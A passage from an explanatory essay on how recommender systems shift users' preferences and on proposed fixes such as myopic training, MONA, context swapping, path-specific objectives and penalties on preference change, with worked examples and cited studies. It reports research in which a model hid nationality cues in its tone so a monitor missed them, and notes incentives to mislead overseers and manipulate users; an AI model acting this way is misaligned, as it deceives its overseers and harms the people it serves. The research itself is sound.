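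The New Mexico measures apply only in that state, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). A larger case, brought by attorneys general from across the country, was due to go to trial in August. In *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026), the California Attorney General announced that the Ninth Circuit had dismissed Meta's appeal, which relied on Section 230, and had refused to delay that trial.

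### Objections to the science

Meta argued in New Mexico that violence, poverty, abuse and many other things damage teenagers' mental health. Biedscheid agreed, but held that this did not excuse the company, because the legal test was whether its platforms were a substantial factor in the harm. A defendant is responsible even when the victims were already unusually vulnerable. He gave a similar answer to the objection that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more, but reduced the payment to reflect other companies' share of the responsibility.

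These are sound legal answers, but they don't establish how much harm ranking causes. The state showed that persistent sadness or hopelessness among New Mexico's high-school students was 16 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2013. Other things also changed in those years, so the trend doesn't show how much of the increase Instagram caused, let alone how much was due to its ranking rather than to notifications or bullying.

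In an internal presentation from August 2022, Meta reported that 18.3 per cent of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used it late at night, when most people would be losing sleep. These figures are evidence of troubling use on a large scale, but they don't show how much of it would remain if Instagram ranked posts without profiling.

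Some critics also object to the word "addiction", but Biedscheid didn't think the label mattered. He found that the design makes the apps highly rewarding, especially for adolescents, and that many people have a very hard time stopping scrolling.

Davila did not need to decide whether profiled feeds harm children, because he found no protected speech that California had to justify restricting. If the Ninth Circuit disagrees, California will have to defend SB 976 with evidence. In its October filing, reported in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), the state called personalised feeds addictive and blamed them for a range of harms to children. The experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit described earlier would give the state little support, since none found that changing the ranking affected well-being.

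## Removing the reward for influencing users

Most of the laws in the previous section limit the information a feed may hold about people. Researchers have also proposed changing what the recommender's training rewards, without restricting that information. The recommender may still detect that a user is tired, lonely or easily provoked, but it is not rewarded for engagement it gains by changing that user.

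In the ten-step example, showing a provocative item first led to 6.5 clicks, compared with 5.0 for showing only safe items, because it left the user more excitable. If training scores the later steps as though the user had not changed, starting with the provocative item scores only 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7 clicks. A long-horizon recommender trained this way will show the safe item, even if it has learned exactly how to provoke people.

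Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change users' preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. A recommender that gained by preserving people's views might hide a good argument from someone it would persuade. Removing the reward for influence makes the recommender indifferent to users' views, so it would show the argument whenever it was worth showing for other reasons. The penalties on preference change in the next section carry more risk of hiding such arguments.

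### Counting only the next response

The simplest method is myopic training. A myopic recommender never chooses provocation in the ten-step example, because it ignores all later clicks.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed how the length of the horizon affects such incentives. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step of this at −100, but once his views have changed he rates each further step at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so a system that plans only one or two steps ahead gains nothing by changing him. They also proved that, in simple cases where a person can change once and never change back, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile if the average reward after it is higher than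 the best available without it.

A short horizon protects users from slow manipulation, but it can also expose them to clickbait, because the recommender ignores later losses of trust. Suppose an ordinary item gets 0.5 clicks. A clickbait headline gets 0.6 but makes the user trust the feed less, so every later item gets only 0.4. A myopic recommender shows the clickbait because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Over ten steps, clickbait followed by ordinary items gets 0.6 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.2 clicks, against 5.0 for ordinary items alone, so a long-horizon recommender avoids it. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

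Myopic recommenders also change people, even without an incentive to do so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and long-horizon training on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that the feed finds easy to satisfy. The long-horizon recommender moved almost all users to the same preferences. The myopic one moved them in the same direction but less strongly, and scored 5.71 for engagement, compared with 7.49 for the long-horizon one. The researchers had designed the users to click more predictably when they had certain tastes, which gave the long-horizon recommender an incentive to move them towards those tastes.

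It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. As an earlier section explained, selection among models can favour long-run effects even when each model is myopic. The prediction target can have the same effect. If engineers train a ranker to predict total clicks over the next ten steps, and treat that total as the response to a single item, the ranker will learn to predict 6.5 clicks for the provocative item and 5.0 for the safe one. Its reward then includes clicks from later steps, even though it looks only one step ahead.

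### Adding a judgement about the future

Myopic training removes the reward for good long-run effects as well as bad ones. In the first section's example, a myopic recommender ranks a video that holds the user for 60 seconds above one that holds them for 40 seconds and brings them back the next day, even if the 40-second video is the first lesson of a good language course.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to recover some of the good effects. The training stays myopic, but the reward for each action becomes

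immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. Suppose an overseer adds 30 points to the language lesson and none to a cliffhanger that also holds people for 40 seconds. The lesson now scores 70 and beats the other video's 60, while the cliffhanger stays at 40. A long-horizon recommender would value the lesson and the cliffhanger equally.

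The tests of MONA used language models and a small grid world, not recommenders. In one test, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using that information.

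The hints came back when the researchers calculated approval from outcomes, using a frozen copy of the model to make the loan decision and basing the approval score on the result. Similarly, a platform that trained its approval model on which items had led to more visits would restore the reward for changing users. The overseer has to judge in advance whether a recommendation looks good.

MONA doesn't help with harm that takes only one step. The simulated therapy chatbot described earlier encouraged susceptible users within a single reply, so myopic training with approval would still have rewarded it unless the overseer objected. A system trained this way also has an incentive to mislead the overseer, and it will miss good strategies that the overseer fails to foresee. The missed strategies are one reason Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems, whose risks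 they consider limited.

### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues designed *context swapping* for cases where selection among models rewards long-run effects. They train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up immediate reward to change its environment, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next.

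Suppose ten versions of a feed serve ten groups of users for ten steps. One version shows the provocative item once to each group it serves, and the other nine show only safe items. If each version keeps its own group, the provoking version gets 6.5 clicks per user and the others get 5.0, so selection favours provocation. If the versions rotate among the groups, the provoking version serves a new group at every step and gets only 10 × 0.2 = 2.0. The others average 6.0 because they take over groups it has already provoked, so selection eliminates the provoking version.

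In the two unit tests from the earlier section, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners trained without selection. The main exception was when there were only ten learners and selection happened at every step. Those learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time in the test that should have taught them to defect.

In the simulated news feed, however, context swapping failed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* repeated the experiment and found that readers' interests drifted less than usual at first but more by the end. Swapping initially slowed learning because each recommender kept being given different readers. Later, the variety stopped the recommenders from fitting one group too closely and made them more accurate. An accurate recommender keeps showing these readers the same topics, so better accuracy produced more drift,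 whether or not the recommenders had an incentive to influence readers.

The method has two weaknesses of its own. Each recommender eventually returns to a copy it has visited before and can benefit from changes it made there, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also grow less alike over time, so each recommender is soon scored on readers who differ from those its last decision affected.

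A platform could apply the idea by assigning each user to a different version of the feed every day. This would spread the benefits of manipulative recommendations across the versions, but also the harm from bad ones. If one of ten versions showed the clickbait headline to every group assigned to it, it would get 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 clicks, while the others, left with distrustful users, would get 4.5 on average. Selecting for clicks would then favour the clickbait, which an ordinary ten-step test would have rejected.

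### Freezing a model of the user

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model estimates what the user would have clicked with their original opinions, and the recommender tries to maximise that estimate. The recommender can plan any number of steps ahead, because changing the user does not change the model's predictions. In the ten-step example, provocation therefore scores 4.7 against 5.0. Farquhar and colleagues regard this design as a special case of MONA in which the model's estimate replaces the real reward entirely.

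The difficulty is obtaining a model of the original user. Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier paper on the same design, suggests either showing each user a single post or assuming that one post doesn't affect how people respond to another. That assumption is false in the cases that matter, since provocation works by changing later responses. Learning from one post per user would avoid the problem but discard nearly all the data. A platform like Kuaishou, whose models use up to 100,000 records per person, would be very unlikely to accept that loss.

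*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the incentive can return if the platform trains the model on its ordinary logs instead. Suppose the logs include many people who saw a provocative item and then clicked more. A model that accounts for what a user has just seen will learn this pattern. It will predict 0.2 clicks for the provocative item and 0.7 for each item after it, for a total of 6.5. A recommender that maximises these predictions will learn to provoke people, even though its reward never includes a real click.

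Kenton and colleagues tell the two cases apart by asking whether the system would behave differently if people responded differently to its recommendations. Suppose provocation had made the people in the logs calmer instead. A model trained on those logs would predict fewer clicks after provocation, and the recommender would stop provoking people. Its choices depend on how recommendations change people, which the researchers treat as a sign of goal-directed influence. A recommender that used only a model of the original user would make the same choices in either case.

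The diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use to detect incentives look the same in both cases. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues conclude that such a diagram is reliable only if the rules connecting its variables don't depend on one another. Here, the rule for predicting clicks depends on how people react to recommendations, because the platform learned it from their reactions.

### When the frozen model goes out of date

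A frozen model of the user can also be accurate at first and become outdated. The man who watched videos about heartbreak after a separation might no longer want them a year later. If the platform had frozen its model of him the week he watched them, the recommender would still earn its highest scores by showing him heartbreak videos.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a worse possibility, which they call *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the platform learns his preferences, the system's best strategy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he starts to lose interest, the system gains by drawing him back, because its reward is still based on his old preferences. Periodically retraining the preference model may not solve this, because the feed will have kept Bob interested in conspiracy theories and the new model will reflect that interest.

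Judging everything by someone's original preferences does not always remove the reason to change those preferences either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his original ambitions encourages him to write, and keeps doing so when he is miserable. The assistant is not rewarded for the misery itself, but the life that his original preferences favour also changes his preferences.

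### Leaving some effects out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* generalises the frozen model. Its method separates *delicate states* from the other things a system can affect. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. Someone's political beliefs are delicate because designers can't specify which beliefs the feed should reward, and altering them to serve the system's objective could do damage. The cost of streaming video isn't delicate, since a company can put a price on it.

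Training then counts the effects of a recommendation except those that pass through the delicate state. Let a be the recommendation under consideration, ā a default action and Z the delicate state. The value of a is the expected value of

r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, after action a, but with Z set to Z(ā),

where Z(ā) is how the delicate state would have developed after the default action. The other consequences of a, such as the data it uses, enter the calculation as usual.

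In the ten-step example, the user's excitability is the delicate state, and the safe item can serve as the default. The calculation then gives 4.7 clicks for the provocative item and 5.0 for the safe one. If the provocative item were the default, each of the nine later steps would count as 0.7 clicks for both options, and the totals would be 6.5 and 6.8. The safe item scores 0.3 higher with either default because the calculation uses the same imagined user for both options.

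A platform can't observe what the user would have been like after an action it didn't take, so it needs an estimate. The researchers suggest three:

- A policy baseline simulates how the user would change under a different recommender that the designers trust, or one that picks items at random.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how people change by themselves, such as a favourite topic becoming slightly more popular with them at each step.
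- A fixed state assumes that the user stays the same, as the frozen preference model does.

The policy baseline is the most principled but needs a good simulation of the whole system. The fixed state is the easiest and works best when people would change little anyway.

A small grid world illustrates how the resulting system behaves. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing adds nothing to the calculated reward and the agent takes the long path.

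The researchers then made the agent act at random 10 per cent of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, the agent took the short path. A feed trained this way would likewise adapt to a taste someone had picked up from friends, which is an advantage over a model that stays frozen for a year. But it would also exploit a change it had caused by accident. If a user had become more excitable, the objective would not reward the recommender for helping them calm down.

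### The news-feed simulation

The main test reused Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty (how often they came back). They considered it wrong for a recommender to try to change users' interests but acceptable for it to win their loyalty with good service.

The experiment changed only the score that decided which recommenders to copy, and left the training of each recommender alone. The fixed-state version calculated this score as if every user still had their starting interests. The policy baseline version calculated it from the interests users would have developed if the feed had picked articles at random.

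Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, and users' loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15 per cent to training time.

The researchers found those small losses in a simulation, where they had written the rules for how users change. They could read each user's interests directly and calculate what would have happened under another recommender. A platform would have to estimate both.

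### Influence without an incentive

Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift in the simulation. Random choice involves no incentive to influence users, so removing that incentive could not have stopped the drift completely.

The method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not meant to change it are unlikely to harm it. The researchers compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But they consider stability very hard to prove, and their simulated readers clearly lack it, since those readers like a topic more every time they see it.

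The harder cases are those in which the content people most want to click also changes them. Suppose the provocative item got 0.6 clicks immediately instead of 0.2. With the user's excitability held fixed, it would be worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.1 clicks, more than the 5.0 for safe items. The recommender would show it for its immediate clicks, and the user would still become more excitable. Myopic training, a frozen model and a path-specific objective would all allow this, and MONA's approval would prevent it only if the overseer objected to the item. The angry political tweets in the Twitter audit may work in much the same way.

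### What experiments can't separate

Experiments also can't measure most path-specific effects. Suppose tonight's video makes someone more likely to open the app tomorrow. Opening the app leads directly to clicks, which the objective should count. It also exposes the person to more posts, which may shift their opinions and so affect their clicks the day after. The objective should exclude this effect on later clicks.

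To calculate the total, the platform would need to know how someone would click if they opened the app tomorrow with the opinions they would have had after seeing the default item tonight. It can observe people who saw the video and people who saw the default item, but nobody is in both conditions at once. This problem doesn't arise for effects that last only one step. For longer effects, the platform has to rely on a simulation, in which a programmer can set visits and opinions separately, or on assumptions that no experiment can fully check.

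The platform also has to observe the delicate state, at least approximately, to hold it fixed. This conflicts with the restrictions on data described earlier. A company that has deleted its data on users' moods can't calculate what reward its recommender would get if those moods stayed the same. Removing the reward for influence requires a better model of users' psychology than many feeds may have, and a company that built one could use it for other purposes.

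### Changes that people want

All these methods except MONA treat welcome and unwelcome influence alike. If a first Spanish lesson leads a user to watch more videos later by getting them interested in Spanish, a path-specific objective that treats tastes as delicate gives the lesson no credit for the extra viewing. The recommender will then show fewer first lessons than many users would like.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing recommenders from shaping preferences, because users often consent to the change. It instead proposes learning people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about what they come to prefer. Someone might want a recommender to interest them in learning Spanish but not in gambling, and the recommender could be rewarded only for the interest in Spanish.

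This would be a better target if platforms could measure it, but a feed can influence meta-preferences too. Someone whose feed has gradually turned them into a gambler may say they are glad of it. The platform could ask people before the change, but they can hardly judge interests they haven't yet imagined. The case for not rewarding any influence is stronger for political beliefs, because rewarding only welcome changes would still reward the feed for changing people's politics.

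Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. The news-feed simulation allowed recommenders to build loyalty, but on a real app loyalty may include the habit of scrolling at two in the morning. If designers leave habits out of the delicate state, the recommender is still fully rewarded for forming them.

### The lack of tests on real feeds

Platforms have long used myopic rankers, but no published study, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to have tested whether any of these methods reduces a real recommender's influence on its users. The evidence for context swapping and path-specific objectives comes from small simulations, and the MONA experiments involved loan applications, programming tasks and a grid world.

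A platform could start by changing how it scores recommenders in live tests, since the news-feed simulation also changed only how recommenders were selected. Before a test, it would fit a model to each user's existing tastes. It would then score each new version by the clicks this model predicts for the items shown, ignoring the user's behaviour during the test. In the ten-step example, the provoking version would score 4.7 instead of 6.5 and lose to the safe one. The platform could use the gap of 1.8 clicks to decide which users to survey, but the gap would not prove that the version had changed anyone, because the extra clicks might reflect existing tastes that the model had missed.

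## Measuring and penalising changes in users' preferences

A recommender that gains nothing by changing its users may still change them, as the simulated news feed in the previous section did. Another approach is to estimate how far a recommender would shift people's preferences and penalise it for that shift, whether or not the shift served any purpose. This requires a way to infer preferences, which platforms cannot observe directly, and a standard for which shifts are acceptable.

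### Estimating preferences from choices

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues start from a *choice model*, a formula that links what people want to what they pick. Each user's preferences u and each item x are lists of numbers, and their dot product u·x is the item's value to that user. The probability of choosing an item from those on offer is proportional to

e^(β u·x),

where β sets how consistently the person picks the items they value most. If football is worth 1 more than cooking to someone, they choose football 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when β is 2. A platform that assumes a value for β can work backwards from the choices to the preferences.

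A neural network then takes the record of what a user saw and chose, and outputs a range of likely preferences for the next step. The choice model turns these into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users chose, so nobody has to label preferences. Because each estimate depends on earlier recommendations, the network also learns how recommendations change preferences.

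To test a new recommender before release, the platform runs it on simulated users. The network predicts how likely a user is to make each choice, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities, then adds the recommendation and the choice to the user's record. Repeating this many times shows where people's preferences would probably end up. Existing users have already spent time with the old feed, so a second network estimates their original preferences from their later choices. The simulation can then start from those estimates with a different recommender.

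### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues name two *safe shifts*, which they trust not to be very harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define harmful shifts. In one, the user keeps their initial preferences. The other is the *natural preference shift*, meaning how the user's preferences would change without steering. Ideally this would describe someone who knew about all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such person exists to supply data, so the researchers use the shift that showing random items would cause.

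The distance between the actual and the safe preferences is the expected value of

D = Σ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ),

where xₜ is the item the user chose at step t, uₜ is their preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what their preferences would have been under the safe shift. If a video is worth 0.9 to someone now but would have been worth 0.3 to them originally, that step adds 0.6.

This formula detects a shift only through the items people choose. If a feed made someone more interested in gambling but kept showing them football, which they liked as much as before, the distance would stay at zero until it showed them gambling videos.

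The penalised objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Since both distances contain the engagement term, the expression simplifies to a weighted sum,

xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ,

where u₀ is the initial preferences, uₜʳⁿᵈ is the preferences after random items, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. In effect, the recommender has to please three versions of the user: the present one, the original one and the one who saw random items. The experiments gave all three equal weight.

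### The simulation

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so the researchers used the simulated users from the previous section, who click more predictably when they have certain tastes. The simulation represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, and users valued an item most when its direction matched their preference. Users' preferences started at around 130 degrees. The researchers trained the preference network on 7,500 simulated histories of 10 steps each and held out another 2,500 to check its predictions.

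The tastes that made users more predictable lay near 80 degrees and, with a stronger effect, near 270. Random items let most users drift towards 80, while the long-horizon recommender drew them towards 270. The table shows how much the chosen items were worth in total, judged by each version of the user's preferences:

| Recommender | Present preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural shifts |
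|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without the penalty got the most engagement, but its items would have had no net value to users judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the items were worth more by users' initial preferences than by their current ones.

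The researchers call the loss of engagement slight. It is about 30 per cent compared with unpenalised long-horizon training, and 8 per cent compared with the unpenalised myopic recommender. The second figure matters more to a platform that already uses a myopic ranker. The penalised myopic recommender beat the unpenalised one on all three measures, but the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

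These scores rely on users' true preferences, which a platform could only estimate. When the researchers used their learned model's estimates instead, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender looked much safer than it was. Its score by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 1.28, and its score by natural shifts rose from −1.09 to 2.05. A platform that approved any recommender with positive scores would therefore have approved this manipulative one. The penalised recommender still ranked higher overall, so the estimates were good enough to compare the two.

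### Doubts about the choice model

The simulated users were designed so that steering them increased engagement. The simulation therefore shows that the method can detect and reduce steering where it occurs, but not how common steering is on real feeds. Part of the 30 per cent loss is engagement that the unpenalised recommender gained only by steering, so a feed with less to gain from steering might lose less.

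The choice model is a more serious weakness. Suppose someone's share of football choices rises from 73 to 88 per cent. A platform that assumes β is always 1 will conclude that their preference for football over cooking has doubled. But the person may have become more decisive while their preference stayed the same. In the simulation, a moderately wrong choice model did little damage, and a worse one did more. A wrong model tends to predict choices less well, so engineers can use its prediction errors to improve it. This won't always work, because different preferences can sometimes lead to exactly the same choices.

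Platforms can test such models with experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, and less of the others, so that the researchers could check whether their model correctly estimated the effect of recommendations on viewing. This kind of experiment tests predictions about users' choices, but not about the preferences behind them.

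Even when a user's changing choices are recorded accurately, their preferences may not have changed. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose tastes never change but who has to discover them by trying things. Someone who has never seen a cooking video may watch one and then start choosing them every night. The method of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would treat this as a shift in preferences and penalise it, even though the feed had only helped the person find out what they liked.

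### How people change

How we judge a feed also depends on how recommendations affect people. The simulated users' tendency to adopt tastes that are easy to satisfy comes from an economic theory. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues object that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues never discuss whether this theory applies to recommenders. Curmei and Haupt's team propose starting from effects that psychologists have measured, and write equations for three of them.

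Under *mere exposure*, people come to like what they see often. Each item moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction γ of the way towards it:

u ← u + γ(x − u).

Suppose someone's liking for sport is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, each sports video counts as 1, and γ is 0.1. After ten sports videos, their liking is 0.72. Under *hedonic adaptation*, by contrast, people's preferences drift back to a fixed baseline whatever the feed shows. If this person's baseline is 0.2, their liking is still 0.2 after ten sports videos, so a penalty on preference change would be zero.

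Under *operant conditioning*, people come to like a type of content more when it is better than they expected and less when it is worse. In the simulations, when a feed kept showing users their favourite item, they liked it more at first. Their expectations then rose until the item disappointed them, and they lost all interest in it before the cycle began again. An auditor would find a large shift or almost none, depending on when they measured it.

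All three effects have some experimental support, though little of it comes from feeds. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra showing of a product shape raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. The equations predict different patterns, such as steady ratings under mere exposure and swings under operant conditioning. Platforms could check these predictions against their own data, which Curmei and colleagues did not have.

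Language models offer another way to simulate users. *SimUSER* tested 50 simulated users whose recommendations were all action or horror films. They came to rate those genres more highly, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This resembles the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more as they see them more often. But the language model may have learned about that effect from its training text, and *SimUSER* calls for more validation.

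Simpler measures, such as engagement and variety of viewing, can't replace a model of how people change. Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender that kept pushing users in whichever direction their tastes had just moved. With users who responded to mere exposure, it achieved more engagement and more varied viewing than a standard recommender. A platform that tracked only those two measures would have counted this steering as an improvement.

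### Random feeds as a standard

Using a random feed to represent natural change is also questionable. Under the mere-exposure rule, random items pull every taste towards the average of all content. If that average is 0, someone whose liking for opera is 0.9 will fall to about 0.31 after ten random items. By the standard of natural shifts, losing two thirds of a liking for opera counts as normal, and preserving that liking by showing opera counts as interference. Under hedonic adaptation, with a baseline of 0.9, the same random feed would have no effect.

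Random recommendations may also influence people more than they should. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random. And most people's tastes develop through friends, school and work, which don't resemble a random feed.

A random feed can also do harm. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) simulated people who could accept a recommended film or look for one elsewhere, where some films were harmful. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated any aspect of it, such as violence, as severe. With action films, users accepted random recommendations 49 per cent of the time and ended up with a harmful film 16 per cent of the time. When the recommender accounted for how users' tastes would change, acceptance rose to 81 per cent and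 harm fell to 5.5 per cent. The simulation assumes that the platform never recommends anything harmful, so an unappealing feed does harm by driving people away. If an app's own content is harmful, driving people away could benefit them.

Chee and colleagues also proved that, in their model, a penalty for harm changes the recommendations only if the recommender accounts for how today's film affects what the user wants later. If it treats preferences as fixed, the feed that gets the most clicks also does the least harm, because every accepted recommendation keeps the user away from harmful films. The recommender therefore chooses the same feed however large the penalty is.

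### Whose preferences should count

Even perfect measurement would leave open which version of a changing person the recommender should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight answers and found a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| The user at the end | Rewards winning over the final judge by any means |
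| The user at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| The user as they would have been without the system | Gives up on improving on that course |
| The user at each moment, with no influence permitted | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| The user now, ignoring the future | Allows clickbait and misses long-run benefits |
| One privileged version, such as a better-informed self | Someone has to choose that version |
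| Every version the user could become | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The last answer is the researchers' own proposal. A system may influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. For Bob, the man from their earlier example whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, this rules out showing him conspiracy theories, because the original Bob objects. It also rules out much harmless influence, such as giving a first Spanish lesson to someone who finds it tedious but would come to love the language. That person's ratings follow the same pattern as Bob's, low before the change and high after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that the ratings alone may not show which kind of influence is legitimate.

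The penalised objective from 2022 combines three of these answers: the user's preferences at each moment, at the start, and after a natural shift. This hedges against choosing the wrong one, but it can still block welcome change. Suppose a Spanish video is now worth 0.9 to someone, would have been worth nothing to them at the start, and would be worth 0.1 after a natural shift, estimated by showing random items. A football video is worth 0.4 in all three cases. With equal weights, football scores 1.2 and Spanish 1.0, so the objective favours football even though the person now values Spanish more than twice as much. The result would be the same if they had taken up Spanish because they had moved to Madrid, since the estimate of their natural shift wouldn't include the move.

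*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* criticises the penalty because it would also discourage changes that users want. One of its authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a penalty on changed tastes would discourage a recommender from helping. The paper suggests that a system able to predict how an item would change someone could ask for their consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The estimates used to calculate the penalty could also be used for these warnings, if they were accurate for individuals as well as on average.

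### Influence budgets

A fixed limit is an alternative to a penalty, which a recommender can always outweigh with enough extra engagement. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose what amounts to an influence budget. At each step t, the designers compare the user's expected preferences under the recommender with their expected preferences under a baseline. If Δₜ is the distance between the two, the recommender must satisfy

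Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step,

where B is the cumulative limit and δ the single-step limit.

Suppose the cumulative limit B is 2, the single-step limit δ is 0.3 and the period is 15 steps. A feed that keeps a user's preferences 0.1 away from the baseline throughout has a total of 1.5, which is within both limits. At a distance of 0.2, the total is 3.0, which breaks the cumulative limit. A feed that moves the user's preferences 0.4 away for only two steps has a total of 0.8 but breaks the single-step limit.

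Kanwal and Tran intend the single-step limit to control how fast preferences change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. A feed could create the full gap of 0.3 in one step and keep it there. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each gap with the previous one.

Measuring changes in expected preferences is a bigger problem. If a feed is equally likely to push someone's opinion 0.5 to the left or 0.5 to the right, their expected opinion doesn't change, so the feed uses none of its budget. Carroll, Foote and colleagues avoid this by comparing the full range of possible outcomes.

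Kanwal and Tran present no experiments to support the proposal, and they leave others to set the limits and choose the baseline. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting and, for educational software, might be a human tutor. They also warn against using no intervention as the baseline when people are already on a harmful path, as with addiction.

Users could instead set the limit on drift in their preferences themselves, like the reactive users described earlier. In a model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who cut back on clicking only enough to keep the drift within a limit they choose can do at least as well in the long run as those who click at a constant rate or cut back until the drift disappears. The platform doesn't need to estimate anything, but users have to notice the drift.

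### The conflict with limits on data

These methods, except for limits that users set for themselves, need the information that data restrictions would remove. The preference network uses a long record of what each person saw and chose. A platform that used only data from the current session could not tell how much anyone's preferences had changed since last year. Estimating someone's preferences also counts as profiling under the GDPR, even if the purpose is to protect them.

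Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that refusing to model influence does more harm than good. They compare it to trying to make an algorithm fair by hiding sensitive traits from it, which fails because other data can act as proxies for those traits. The argument is strongest for influence that doesn't depend on knowing the individual, such as the provocation in the ten-step example, because a platform that measured nothing about its users' preferences could still change them this way without knowing it.

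But a model that can predict harmful shifts can also help to produce them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders inside their learned model of users, both with and without the penalty. When they tested the recommender trained without the penalty on the simulated users rather than the learned model, it scored 6.40 for engagement but −1.24 by the users' initial preferences. A company could turn the protective system into a manipulative one just by dropping two terms from the objective. The 2024 paper replies that companies can already steer people by rewarding a system for the outcome they want. That is a fair defence of a mathematical framework, but a weaker one of a trained model of a platform's users, because a company could use the model to test its steering before anyone saw it.

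Della Lena and colleagues suggest a way to help users without estimating their preferences. If someone has only ever seen football clips set to loud music, they can't tell which of the two they enjoy, so a feed can help by showing them separately. To find such combinations, the platform needs a viewing history that shows what the person has experienced together, but no record of how they reacted. Popular combinations slow people's discovery of what they enjoy the most. The approach assumes that tastes are fixed, so it can't detect a feed that changes them.

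A better compromise would be to separate measurement from ranking. A platform could recruit a panel of volunteers to share their full histories, and an outside auditor could use that data to compare recommenders before release. Everyone else's feed could run on much less data. The panel would have to see varied recommendations, or the model could not predict the effects of a new recommender. It would also need to include enough vulnerable people, who may be the least likely to volunteer. Even without enough of them, the auditor could reject a recommender that shifts most people's preferences.

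## What the constraints cost in engagement

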